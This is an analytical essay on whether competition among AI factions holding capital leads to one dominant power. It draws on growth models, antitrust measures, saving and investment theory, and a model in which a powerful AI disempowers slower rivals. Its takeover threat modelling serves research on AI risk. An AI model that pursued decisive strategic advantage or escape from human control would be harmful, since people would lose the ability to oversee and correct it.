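# Whether economic competition among AI factions ends in a single dominant power

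## The question and its terms

Economic competition among AI systems is rivalry in which groups of AI systems, together with any people who own or direct them, hold capital and try to increase it by earning, investing, lending and buying. Some writers on the future of AI expect this rivalry to end with one group dominant, while others expect several groups, or a great many, to persist.

Suppose five such groups, A to E, hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent of their combined capital. They run data centres, factories and laboratories, trade with one another, and may buy one another's assets if the owner agrees to sell. None can dictate to the other four. The economy then doubles in size many times. The question is whether there are still five groups at the end.

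Growth alone does not make one group dominant. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a baseline in its essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) in which economies growing at the same percentage rate keep their relative sizes. After twenty doublings, the five groups would be about a million times richer and would still hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent.

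A small difference in growth rates changes this if it lasts. Suppose A doubles eleven times for every ten times each of the others doubles. When the others have doubled twenty times, A holds about 63 percent of the total, and when they have doubled a hundred times, it holds 99.8 percent. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on whether anything sustains or closes such a difference, and on whether some of the five sell out in the meantime.

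### Factions, poles and money

An AI faction is a group of AI systems, with any humans who own or direct them, that acts toward common goals and controls its own capital. A company with an AI workforce is a faction, but ten thousand copies of one model rented to ten thousand customers are not, because the copies serve different goals and have no capital of their own. Countries are harder to classify. Forethought treats countries and trading blocs as the competitors, but concedes that the United States does not currently act as a single coordinated player, since its companies compete to sell abroad the technology that a government seeking dominance would keep at home.

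In a multipolar world, several factions hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. In a unipolar world, one decision-maker holds the highest power and no rival can threaten it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the unipolar case a "singleton", which he defines by two powers in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

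This definition concerns who makes decisions at the highest level and leaves open how many agents exist below it. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or a moral code that nearly everyone adopts and helps enforce. Bostrom allows that a singleton might contain a huge variety of independent agents with their own goals, and might do little more than guarantee security. Five factions could therefore keep trading forever in a unipolar world if some authority above them were too strong for all five together to overthrow.

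In money-mediated competition, factions compete by earning, investing, lending and buying under enforced property rights, rather than by force. Consolidation is a lasting fall in the number of independent factions that together hold most capital.

The exclusion of force matters a great deal, as one can see from a model that contains almost nothing else. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, ask how many superintelligent AIs will shape the future. In their simplest model the first powerful AI needs a time AT to prepare an attack that permanently disempowers any undefended rival. The second AI starts later by a lag LT and needs a time DT to prepare its defence. A unipolar outcome follows whenever

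AT < LT + DT.

With an average lag of 60 time units, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, a single dominant power is close to certain. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, the probability falls to about 0.3 percent. Wealth affects the model's result only by changing these times. Where property rights hold, a faction that arrives 60 days late loses 60 days of earnings and perhaps some customers, but it keeps what it owns and can continue to invest it.

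### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

A prediction that AI "will end in monopoly" can mean at least four things: a single seller in one market, a few firms across the whole economy, one owner of most capital, or one power that nobody can resist. Evidence for one of these outcomes is often weak evidence for the next.

Monopoly in a single market is already fairly common. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and Forethought uses it to illustrate how far each country depends on others for essential steps of production. Yet ASML's annual sales are less than a thousandth of world output. In the example, E could be the sole supplier of such machines and still hold a tenth of the capital. It would have a strong bargaining position with A, B, C and D, but no particular control over the rest of what they do.

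An economy can be concentrated without a monopoly in any market. The five factions might all sell in every market, from electricity to medicine, and leave no room for a sixth competitor of any size. Even then, the economy might have no single owner, because each faction could be a company with millions of shareholders. Conversely, one owner might hold controlling stakes in ten thousand firms in ten thousand markets, and counting firms would not reveal this.

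People arguing about AI most often overlook the difference between owning most capital and being too powerful to resist. Bostrom calls the latter a decisive strategic advantage, meaning an advantage large enough to permit complete world domination. An actor might have this advantage and decline to use it, so having it is not quite the same as being a singleton. Forethought asks whether a country could gain such an advantage without aggression, by growing until it produced more than 99 percent of global output. The gap between wealth and power is narrow at that share, because the country could outspend everyone else on arms by about a hundred to one, but it is wide at 60 percent.

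Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, put numbers on this in the comments to KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book of that year. If a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times as productive, its output would be about $10 trillion, a modest fraction of the roughly $80 trillion the world then produced. At 1,000 times, it would be smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its productive assets confiscated than to seize everyone else's without serious repercussions. He made an exception for a rapid jump in capabilities that took the world by surprise.

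Another participant in the same discussion had objected that the whole economy is the wrong measure, because control of a small, well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. A third cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others replied that epidemics, hostage-taking and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of their success. That reply weakens the case as evidence about superior technology, but conquerors still need not first be the richest party. Majority ownership is therefore not necessary for irresistible power, and it is not sufficient either.

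### Measuring concentration

Economists and competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent give an index of 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A single owner gives the maximum of 10,000, and many tiny firms give a figure near zero. A merger always raises the index, because combining holders of *a* and *b* percent adds (*a* + *b*)² − (*a*² + *b*²) = 2*ab*. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized holders that would produce the same score, which is about 2.6 for an index of 3,800.

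The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) classifies a market above 1,800 points as highly concentrated. In such a market, U.S. antitrust agencies presume that a merger adding more than 100 points is likely to enhance market power. Factions A to E score 2,250 at the outset, and five equal factions would score 2,000. If A bought E, the score would rise by 600. A competition regulator that treated the whole economy as one market would thus already be worried about a world that the AI literature counts as multipolar.

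In the teaching note *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, Snyder (2024) stresses that the index and the market shares behind it depend on how one defines the market. Snyder cites Jeff Bezos's testimony to Congress in July 2020 that Amazon accounted for less than 1 percent of a $25 trillion global market. Amazon's share of American online retail was many times larger. An index of capital ownership has a similar problem, since someone must decide which assets to count, what prices to use, and who ultimately owns them.

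The index also doesn't show whether the smaller factions can together match the largest. One holder with 60 percent and eight with 5 percent each give 3,600 + 200 = 3,800, the same score as shares of 50, 30 and 20. The two smaller factions in the 50-30-20 case can together match the largest, but the eight small ones in the other case cannot. Forethought's argument depends on this difference, because it holds that a country or bloc with less than half of world output cannot expect to outgrow everyone else, since the others can trade among themselves as a larger bloc. The leader's share is therefore worth quoting beside the index.

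### Where the question comes from

In his paper on singletons, Bostrom also hypothesised that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form one, and judged this "more likely true than not". The main historical support is the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. Conquest and treaties played a large part in this political trend, so it is only weak evidence of what trade and investment would do by themselves. Bostrom noted that some technologies might work against a singleton, such as cryptography, which makes central control harder.

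In 2014 Bostrom considered the narrower question of whether a world that still had several powers after machine intelligence arrived would continue to have several. He described three ways it might not. A second technological leap could give one power a decisive strategic advantage. Organisations whose digital members all shared one goal could outgrow human organisations, whose size is limited by divided loyalties. Or the rivals could agree to a treaty and create an enforcer that none of them could later resist. The growth of organisations is the most clearly economic of the three.

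The economist Robin Hanson started from a competitive economy of emulations, which are computer simulations of particular human brains. Employers can copy a good worker as easily as a file, so competition pushes wages down toward the cost of running one more copy. Ordinary supply and demand explain most of this, and nobody has to be dominant for it to happen. The argument shows that workers in an economy of digital minds can compete intensely, but a competitive labour market is compatible with almost any number of owners of the computers.

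In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge sorted AI futures into "AI monotheism", in which one system becomes vastly more capable than the rest and takes control, and "AI polytheism", in which many coexist. In 2026 Millidge divided the polytheistic case into an oligopoly of a few AIs in rough balance and a world of very many. There is no sharp line between few and very many, but the number of AIs affects the method of analysis. With a handful, one has to reason about each AI's strategy toward the others, as game theory does. With millions, one uses the tools of market economics and evolutionary biology. Factions A to E are an oligopoly. They would move toward a single AI if they consolidated and toward a world of very many if new competitors entered.

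Forecasts differ, partly because they are about different questions. In *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, 59 forecasters gave a singleton a 33 percent chance. That question is due to resolve by 2050, whereas Bostrom set no deadline when he judged a singleton more likely than not. Both estimates cover every route to a singleton, including war and treaty, so neither shows how likely economic competition is to produce one.

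### Property, and five routes to consolidation

Competition through money requires someone to enforce property and contracts, against the strongest faction as well as the weakest. E can refuse A's offer only because A cannot take the assets anyway. B lends to A because a court, or something that does the same job, will make A repay. Once enforcement fails, shares of capital no longer predict much, and the contest depends on attack and defence times of the kind Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model. The question of who could enforce the law against a faction that owned most of the economy is as much political as economic.

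Even with enforcement, five processes could reduce the number of factions. The faction with the best AI or the largest economy may grow at a higher percentage rate than its rivals, so that its lead compounds. Wealth may concentrate without any technological lead if some owners earn higher returns or reinvest more of their earnings. Organisations may grow larger if AI workers with common goals and fast communication remove the coordination costs that now limit firm size. Markets may end up with a single seller where serving the most customers makes a product better or cheaper. Finally, one faction may buy the others at prices their owners accept.

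## Whether a faction that leads in AI keeps growing faster than its rivals

A leading faction increases its share of total output only if it grows faster than its rivals. Its size might make it grow faster, though this mostly doesn't happen in an economy that relies on human workers, because doubling the machines without doubling the workers yields less than twice the output, and new workers take about twenty years to raise. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any work a person can, would remove that limit, because an economy could then spend its output on more labour as well as more machines.

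Tom Davidson's Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the world bases its main argument on this loop from output to labour and back to output. By itself, the loop produces fast but steady growth, because doubling both machines and workers roughly doubles output. But a larger economy can also fund more research, and better technology raises what every machine and worker produces. Growth could then become superexponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate rises as the economy grows. Davidson concedes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

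### Growth that speeds up with size

The essay illustrates the argument with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment equals k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. Suppose that k is 1 and that two economies, which neither trade with nor copy each other, start at 0.6 and 0.4.

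| Time | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 86% |
| 1.6 | 15.00 | 1.11 | 93% |

The follower never shrinks or loses anything it owned, and at time 1.5 it produces two and a half times its starting output. The leader's output becomes infinite at time 1.67, shortly after the last row. Physical limits would end the acceleration before then, so the equation can describe only a limited period of it.

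Both economies move along the same curve, and the follower always reaches each level of output 0.83 time units after the leader. As growth speeds up, output rises more during that delay, so the gap in output widens. An economy 50 percent larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead when both grow at 3 percent a year. If the rival is still 14 years behind when output doubles every two years, the leader is seven doublings ahead and produces 128 times as much. Forethought therefore estimates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to produce nearly everything.

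### Trade and self-sufficiency

When two economies trade extensively, each can use what the other makes, so each one's growth depends on their combined output rather than on its own output alone. This is the basis for Forethought's rule that a faction needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

Among the five factions, A's share can grow, shrink or stay the same, depending on who trades with whom. Suppose that A to E start with their original shares, from 30 percent for A down to 10 percent for E, and that each follows the equation with k at 1. If none of them trades, A holds 61 percent by time 3 and E holds 3 percent. If B, C, D and E trade with one another but not with A, they grow as one economy that starts at 0.7, and A's share falls to about 10 percent by time 1.2. If all five trade freely, they grow at the same rate and their shares don't change.

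A leader might still come to produce more than half of world output. The United States produces about a quarter, a ratio of one to three with the rest of the world. Forethought notes that Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar gain would raise the American ratio to eight to three, or a little over 70 percent of the total. The comparison is generous, because Britain started from roughly 1 percent and took several centuries. A leader could pass half sooner through alliances, since the United States and its allies already produce more than that.

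Having more than half of world output is of little use to a country that cannot make its own chips. If trade ended suddenly, every country would have to rebuild the steps of production it lacks. Forethought supposes that this would cut everyone's output to a third. The leader would still have more than half of the total and could still outgrow the others. If its output doubled every year, it would recover the loss in about nineteen months. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw in order to get terms of trade that preserved its growth advantage.

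The argument's weak point is its assumption that everyone loses equally when a deal fails. A leader that depends on a single foreign supplier of chip-making machines may lose far more than the supplier, which can wait a few months and deal with whoever comes second. Owning more than half of output gives the leader a strong bargaining position only against parties whose products it can replace.

### Diffusion and the length of a lead

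Forethought finds diffusion the most convincing objection to the idea that a leader keeps growing faster. A leader has to discover new technology, while followers can copy it. In the twentieth century, Japan and China grew much faster than the United States by adopting existing methods. AI models can be cheap to imitate, and rivals can also learn a good deal from physical products, for example by buying a robot and taking it apart.

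The leader also has a strong reason to sell AI services abroad. AI supplies cognitive labour, which is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and manual workers, and no single country has most of these. In the essay's example, American AI systems direct workers in German factories to build better robots, which then build the next generation of robots in Germany. A ban on such sales would cost American companies much of their revenue and might send their customers to Chinese competitors.

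The essay therefore concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to block diffusion. This might come from a small group that had seized power, or from the United States and its allies if they extended their export controls on AI chips. Members of a winning bloc might hesitate for fear that some of them would later outgrow the others in the same way.

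The German example shows that production would spread, but not necessarily wealth. American companies might own the German robots, or earn enough from selling AI to buy the factories, and the essay doesn't rule out either possibility. A country can at least tax the robots and factories within its borders. An AI faction that competes through money has only what it owns, so who owns the robots matters more to it than where they are.

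In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) grants Paul Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects progressing side by side. Kokotajlo judges that on several occasions in the past 300 years, one nation could have conquered the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. For instance, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as a thirty-year lead was then. Kokotajlo also argues that secrecy could be practical for a single AI project even if it isn't for a whole country.

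A project can build such a lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, because every project can use the public ideas and the leader can also use those it has kept secret. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because the people and institutions involved would still be human. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build a bomb. Investors could support the leader for years, so it would not have to sell its discoveries. The essay gave a chance of 30 percent or more that a single project would gain the ability to take over.

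Kokotajlo later withdrew the central step of his argument. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for "decisive strategic advantage") says that his "original argument was wrong" because it confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a leader has 300 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals gain 100 ideas a year. The leader is three years ahead. If everyone's progress becomes ten times faster, the rivals gain 300 ideas in about sixteen weeks. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 ideas that its rivals lack.

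If nobody shared anything, the lead in time would stay constant, as it does in Forethought's equation. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart and stay three seconds apart, even though the distance between them grows as they accelerate. Public research speeds up both the leader and its rivals. If the leader finds only 10 percent of its new ideas itself and takes the rest from public sources, its lead in time shrinks sharply as the whole field speeds up. Kokotajlo still thought that a corporation doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

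This makes the leader's share of research at least as important as its secrecy. How quickly followers can copy the leader also depends on their tools. Human engineers might take months to work out how a new robot functions, and by then it could be obsolete. Engineers with AI only slightly worse than the leader's would be much quicker, and there is no obvious reason copying would be harder to automate than invention.

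### One company against the world

A company is easier to coordinate than a country, and it can refuse any trade that would help its rivals. According to Forethought, a company would first need a monopoly on the best AI to outgrow everyone else, which it might get by being first to automate AI research and then buying up most of the computing power. It would then control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality, but would still lack machines, factories and vehicles. The world has roughly $400 trillion of productive physical capital, so even spending $1 trillion a year would not buy a majority of it.

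The company would therefore have to own capital that reproduces itself, such as robots that build robots. Suppose it starts with $1 trillion of such capital and keeps its AI monopoly for another nine months. If the capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world has. If it doubles every year, it takes almost nine years to pass $400 trillion, long after the monopoly has ended. The company needs between eight and nine doublings before its rivals catch up, so with a six-month lead, its capital would have to double about every three weeks. The starting sum matters less, since beginning with $250 billion adds just two doublings.

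The essay estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI arrives, which makes the company's success unlikely. In a note added later, the relevant moment is instead the end of a "software intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves AI software without needing many more chips. By then the company would have far more capable AI and would have had longer to experiment with robots, so faster doubling becomes more plausible. The company's success is still not likely, because it would also have to keep its monopoly and get through the period without government intervention.

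The arithmetic also leaves out any change in the rest of the world's capital and the possibility that suppliers will demand a large part of the gains in return for their machines and knowledge. It values every robot at the price of the first, but machines that double in number every month would soon be cheap. The company might therefore have most of the world's productive capacity while owning well under half of the world's wealth by market value.

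### A model with two blocs

Forethought treats diffusion as an objection to its equation, whereas a model from RAND, an American policy research organisation, includes both diffusion and self-reinforcing growth. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), which presents the model, defines its title as a situation in which economic feedback keeps widening a lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The model tracks three gaps between a leading bloc and a following bloc. The technology gap, x, compares how good their AI is. The deployment gap, z, compares how widely they use AI in production, and the hardware gap, h, compares how much infrastructure they have to run it on. The gaps are logarithms, so 0 means equality and 1 means that the leader has about 2.7 times as much.

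Once the initial head start is over, and as long as neither bloc runs short of hardware, two equations govern the outcome:

rate of change of x = λx·x + β·z

rate of change of z = ρ·x + λz·z

The coefficient λx is negative when technology diffuses, because a gap then closes by itself. Imitation and saturated markets make λz negative in the same way. The coefficient β measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it widely, and ρ measures how far better AI leads to wider use. When λx and λz are both negative, the lead widens if

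βρ > λxλz

If the technology gap were held at 1, the deployment gap would settle at ρ/|λz|. A deployment gap of that size can in turn sustain a technology gap of βρ/(λxλz). If this figure is more than 1, the lead grows with each round of this feedback, even though technology keeps diffusing.

Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so that either gap on its own would halve in about three and a half years, and suppose the gaps x and z both start at 0.25. If investment adjusts immediately, the income gap is x + z, which makes the leader 65 percent richer at the start.

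| | Weak feedback | Strong feedback |
|---|---|---|
| β and ρ | 0.1 each | 0.3 each |
| βρ compared with λxλz | 0.01 < 0.04 | 0.09 > 0.04 |
| Income ratio at start | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Income ratio after 10 years | 1.20 | 3.9 |
| Income ratio after 20 years | 1.07 | 40 |

Both columns have the same diffusion and the same initial lead. They differ only in how strongly technology and deployment reinforce each other.

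A hardware shortage limits how much AI the leader can deploy, but it may not protect the follower, because a richer bloc can also build more data centres. Under fast investment, the lead can widen despite the shortage when βμ > λx(λh + μ), where μ measures how strongly an income gap feeds into the hardware gap and λh measures how quickly a hardware gap closes by itself. One of Sytsma's illustrative cases sets λx and λh at −0.2, β at 0.9 and μ at 0.1. The left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, so the lead grows. This case requires very strong learning from deployment, and Sytsma acknowledges that β and ρ have no empirical precedent.

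### What the simulations show

Because nobody knows the coefficients, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing their values at random from wide ranges. The leader got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and each run covered twenty years. Investment adjusted quickly to differences in productivity in half of the runs and slowly in the other half.

The blocs converge in about 20 percent of the runs and reach a hundredfold income gap in about half. Two equal blocs would reach that gap in twenty years if one grew about 26 percentage points a year faster than the other. A longer head start makes extreme gaps more common but hardly affects whether the blocs converge. With fast investment, 46 percent of runs reach the hundredfold gap after a three-month head start and 62 percent after a 24-month one, while the share that converges stays near 20 percent.

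Most of these extreme outcomes come from self-reinforcing AI progress, in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. In the model, a positive λx means that a technology lead grows by itself in this way. Of the 2,024 runs that reach a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) have a positive λx. Reinvestment in hardware drives another 80, and the loop between deployment and technology drives the remaining two. In a shorter essay also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and about 14.5 years without it.

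These percentages depend heavily on the ranges. Sytsma draws λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive in five-eighths of draws. Since λz is always negative, a positive λx makes λxλz negative, and βρ cannot be smaller than that, so these runs diverge whatever the other values are. The remaining three-eighths, about 1,500 runs, should have a negative λx. Only 82 of those, or roughly 5 percent, reach a hundredfold gap, compared with nearly 80 percent of the others. The lower figure applies if technological leads are certain to erode, and the higher one if they are certain to compound.

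The upper limit of 0.50 rests on a series of guesses. Sytsma starts from AI software whose effectiveness doubles about every six months, then assumes that automated research makes this four times as fast, that half of the gain matters for overall technology, and that a quarter of that half survives diffusion as a lasting gap. On these assumptions, a gap between a bloc with automated research and one without it would open at about 0.5 a year. But the model uses this figure as the rate at which an existing gap grows in proportion to its size. The two rates agree only when the gap x is 1, so the calculation gives little support to a λx of 0.5 when the lead is small.

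Many of the diverging runs also diverge only mildly. About 28 percent of all runs diverge without reaching the hundredfold gap, and in these the leader is on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower after twenty years. Together with the converging runs, they make up about half of the total. "Multipolar" would describe them at least as well as "dominance", since a 30 percent advantage would not let one bloc dictate to the other.

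The RAND model's coefficients also stay fixed, so a follower that is ten times poorer finds it no easier to catch up than one that is 10 percent poorer. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap could become very large but stay finite, rather than widen without limit. The model has only two blocs, so nobody can switch sides, join forces or sell to both. In the earlier example with five factions, the trading bloc of B, C, D and E turned A from a leader into a laggard. The RAND model can represent that bloc only if the modeler assumes from the start that it exists.

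The model is most useful for separating the mechanisms. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower restricts the leader's chips, research and infrastructure once the leader is five times as rich. Strong restrictions averted the hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the runs without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 12 percent of those with it. Estimating whether AI progress reinforces itself would therefore be more useful than running the model again with the same ranges.

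### Estimates from 2026

The most direct evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In 2026 it spent eleven weeks studying the AI company Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, at roughly 29 points a year instead of 15 on an index that combines many tests. The 95 percent confidence interval for this ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, and the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests.

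METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the increase in the pace of progress. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. METR also judged that growth in computing power could not explain the increase, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence for this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

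AI may be speeding up research itself by more than overall progress suggests. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that AI assistance does not directly supply more chips or data, and that new ideas get harder to find, so it must more than double the speed of research work to double overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is progress, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. METR's estimate also led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, to bring their forecasts forward. They now expect AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

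All this makes it much easier to believe that AI speeds up AI research, but it does not yet show that λx is positive, because λx concerns the gap between leader and follower. If Anthropic's rivals use equally good AI for their own research, everyone speeds up together. A leader widens the gap only to the extent that its research tools are better than its rivals', for instance because it uses its newest models for some months before selling them. METR studied only one company, so we cannot infer from its estimate how much of the acceleration competitors share.

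The research group Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range from four months to fourteen. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced an open-weight model, Kimi K3. A day later, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) placed it third on one independent index, behind two American models.

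So followers are still close behind, and these averages show no sign of a leader pulling away. But in Forethought's equation, the delay also stays constant while the leader's share grows. If progress at the frontier becomes twice as fast, a four-month delay represents twice as much progress. Diffusion can keep followers' capabilities close to the leader's only if the delay shrinks as the field accelerates.

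The AI frontier may have moved faster than its average in 2026, with followers keeping up in points. Open-weight models trail the frontier by four months, which corresponds to an average gap of 8 points on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months. A few months of data cannot establish a trend, though, and scores on different scales can give quite different impressions. Caixin Global (2026), for instance, cites Stanford's AI Index for a performance gap of only 2.7 percent between the top American and Chinese models. That figure does not show how long the gap would take to close, or how much it is worth to a customer.

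Matching the leader's AI also doesn't guarantee a follower an equal economy. In the shorter *Decisive Economic Advantage* essay, Sytsma observes that the follower can still lag in deployment and computing infrastructure. A bloc with equally good AI but a tenth of the chips can run far fewer AI workers, so it will earn correspondingly less money to spend on building more chips.

### From countries to AI factions

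The growth equations for countries apply to factions with little change, since x can measure the gap between two companies as well as between two states. Secrecy may well be easier for a faction. Kokotajlo argues that whole economies are much leakier than AI projects, and Forethought expects diffusion to be less of a problem for a single company. But a faction usually starts smaller than a country and has to buy more of what it needs, so its suppliers have more influence over how fast it grows.

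Under shared property law, factions can own parts of one another, which the two-bloc model leaves out. If B holds a tenth of A's shares, B's part of their combined wealth cannot fall below about a tenth, however far A's business outgrows B's. A leader that wants to dominate would refuse to sell shares, but it would then have to finance its expansion through borrowing or earnings. How fast a faction's wealth grows therefore depends on what it owns and how much it saves, as well as on the quality of its AI.

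Technology also presumably has limits, and a leader that reaches them first must slow down while its followers are still catching up. Forethought therefore expects even a 90 percent share of world output to be temporary if it rests on better technology alone. The leader could make its dominance permanent by claiming resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest while it was ahead would keep its advantage after everyone had the same machines. If claims were proportional to output, a leader with 60 percent of world output would get 60 percent of the new resources, and its share would not rise. Forethought leaves open whether a leader of that size could take more than 90 percent of them by arriving first.

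## Whether capital ends up with one owner

If diffusion succeeds and factions A to E all have the same AI, robots and chips, none of them has a technological lead to widen. Their capital can still grow at different rates, because one faction may reinvest more of its income, make better forecasts, or have better luck. Each of these differences has its own mathematical model, and in each model a single owner can end up with nearly all the capital.

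### Saving

The usual economic model of saving comes from the mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published it in 1928. A household, or here a faction, decides each year how much of its income to consume and how much to invest. It values consumption next year at β times the same consumption now, so a patient household has a β close to 1. If capital earns a return r after wear and tear, a household is content to keep its capital constant when

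β(1 + r) = 1

A household with a β of 0.97 needs a return of about 3.1 percent, and one with a β of 0.95 needs about 5.3 percent. Ramsey conjectured that if both lived in the same economy, the more patient household would end up with all the capital, and the economist Robert Becker proved it in 1980. The patient household keeps investing, and the growing stock of capital pushes the return down to 3.1 percent. At that return, the impatient household consumes its capital until none is left. Becker made the usual assumption that no household could go into debt. *Pareto-Optima for a Generalized Ramsey Model* (2019) relaxes this condition and requires only that all households together never owe more than they own.

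The impatient household in Becker's model still earns wages, while an AI faction may have no income except from its capital. But if AI can do all the work, returns may not fall as capital accumulates, and then nobody has to shrink. Suppose capital earns 30 percent a year. A reinvests all of its income, and B reinvests four-fifths and spends the rest, so A grows at 30 percent and B at 24 percent. If they start out equal, A has 99 times as much as B after

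ln 99 / ln(1.30/1.24) ≈ 97 years

and therefore owns 99 percent of their combined capital. By then B is more than a billion times as rich as it was at the start.

The same habits would take about 480 years to have this effect if capital earned 5 percent, because A would grow at 5 percent and B at 4. So a fast-growing economy concentrates ownership sooner if factions spend a fixed share of their income. The return makes no difference if they spend a fixed share of their capital instead. If A spent nothing and B spent about 4.6 percent of its capital each year, B would fall behind at the same speed at any rate of return.

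A single winner also requires one faction to save more than every other. If two factions both reinvest all their income, they keep their relative positions forever, and only the factions that reinvest less fall behind. Such ties are rare among people but could be common among AI systems designed to accumulate capital, since no faction can reinvest more than all of its income.

### Skill

Investors who forecast badly tend to lose money to those who forecast well. Suppose a new chip design has a 60 percent chance of working. A believes the chance is 60 percent and B believes it is 50 percent. Each divides its capital between claims that pay if the design works and claims that pay if it fails, in proportion to what it believes. If the design works, A's wealth relative to B's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and if it fails, by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Over many such bets, the logarithm of their wealth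 ratio grows on average by

0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

per bet. If they start out equal, A typically owns 99 percent after about 230 bets. Small errors cost far less. If B believed the chance was 59 percent, the same result would take about 22,000 bets.

If B also believes 60 percent, both multipliers equal 1 and the ratio never changes. Investors with the same beliefs buy the same claims, so they win and lose together. This is why equally accurate investors can all survive, in the sense that no investor's share of wealth shrinks to nothing.

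The Kelly rule is to divide one's capital among bets in proportion to their true chances of winning, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that if everyone saves at the same rate, investors who follow this rule eventually hold all the wealth. If nobody follows it, the most accurate investor may still lose, for instance by betting too boldly. Starting from this result, Sandroni (2000) showed in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* that accuracy does decide who ends up with the wealth when investors are equally patient and choose how much to save.

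*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended this to investors who differ in patience. If markets are complete, meaning that people can buy a claim on every possible outcome, survival depends only on patience and beliefs, and patience can outweigh accuracy. In the chip example, with one bet a year, B would win in the end despite its worse forecasts if its β were 3 percent higher than A's.

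Kogan, Ross and colleagues show that the result holds if either the economy's resources or investors' relative risk aversion is bounded, but that it cannot be extended much beyond these cases. An economy growing at 30 percent a year has no obvious bound on its resources, so the result would have to depend on how its investors treat risk.

When markets are incomplete, capital may not flow to the better forecaster, as Blume and Easley found. Suppose B overestimates what its private laboratories will earn and so reinvests 90 percent of its income, while A forecasts correctly and reinvests 80 percent. If nobody sells claims on the success of B's laboratories, A cannot profit from B's mistake, and B may outgrow A because of that mistake. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) consider when limits on borrowing or trading might be desirable among investors who disagree.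 Such limits would also slow the losses of those who forecast badly.

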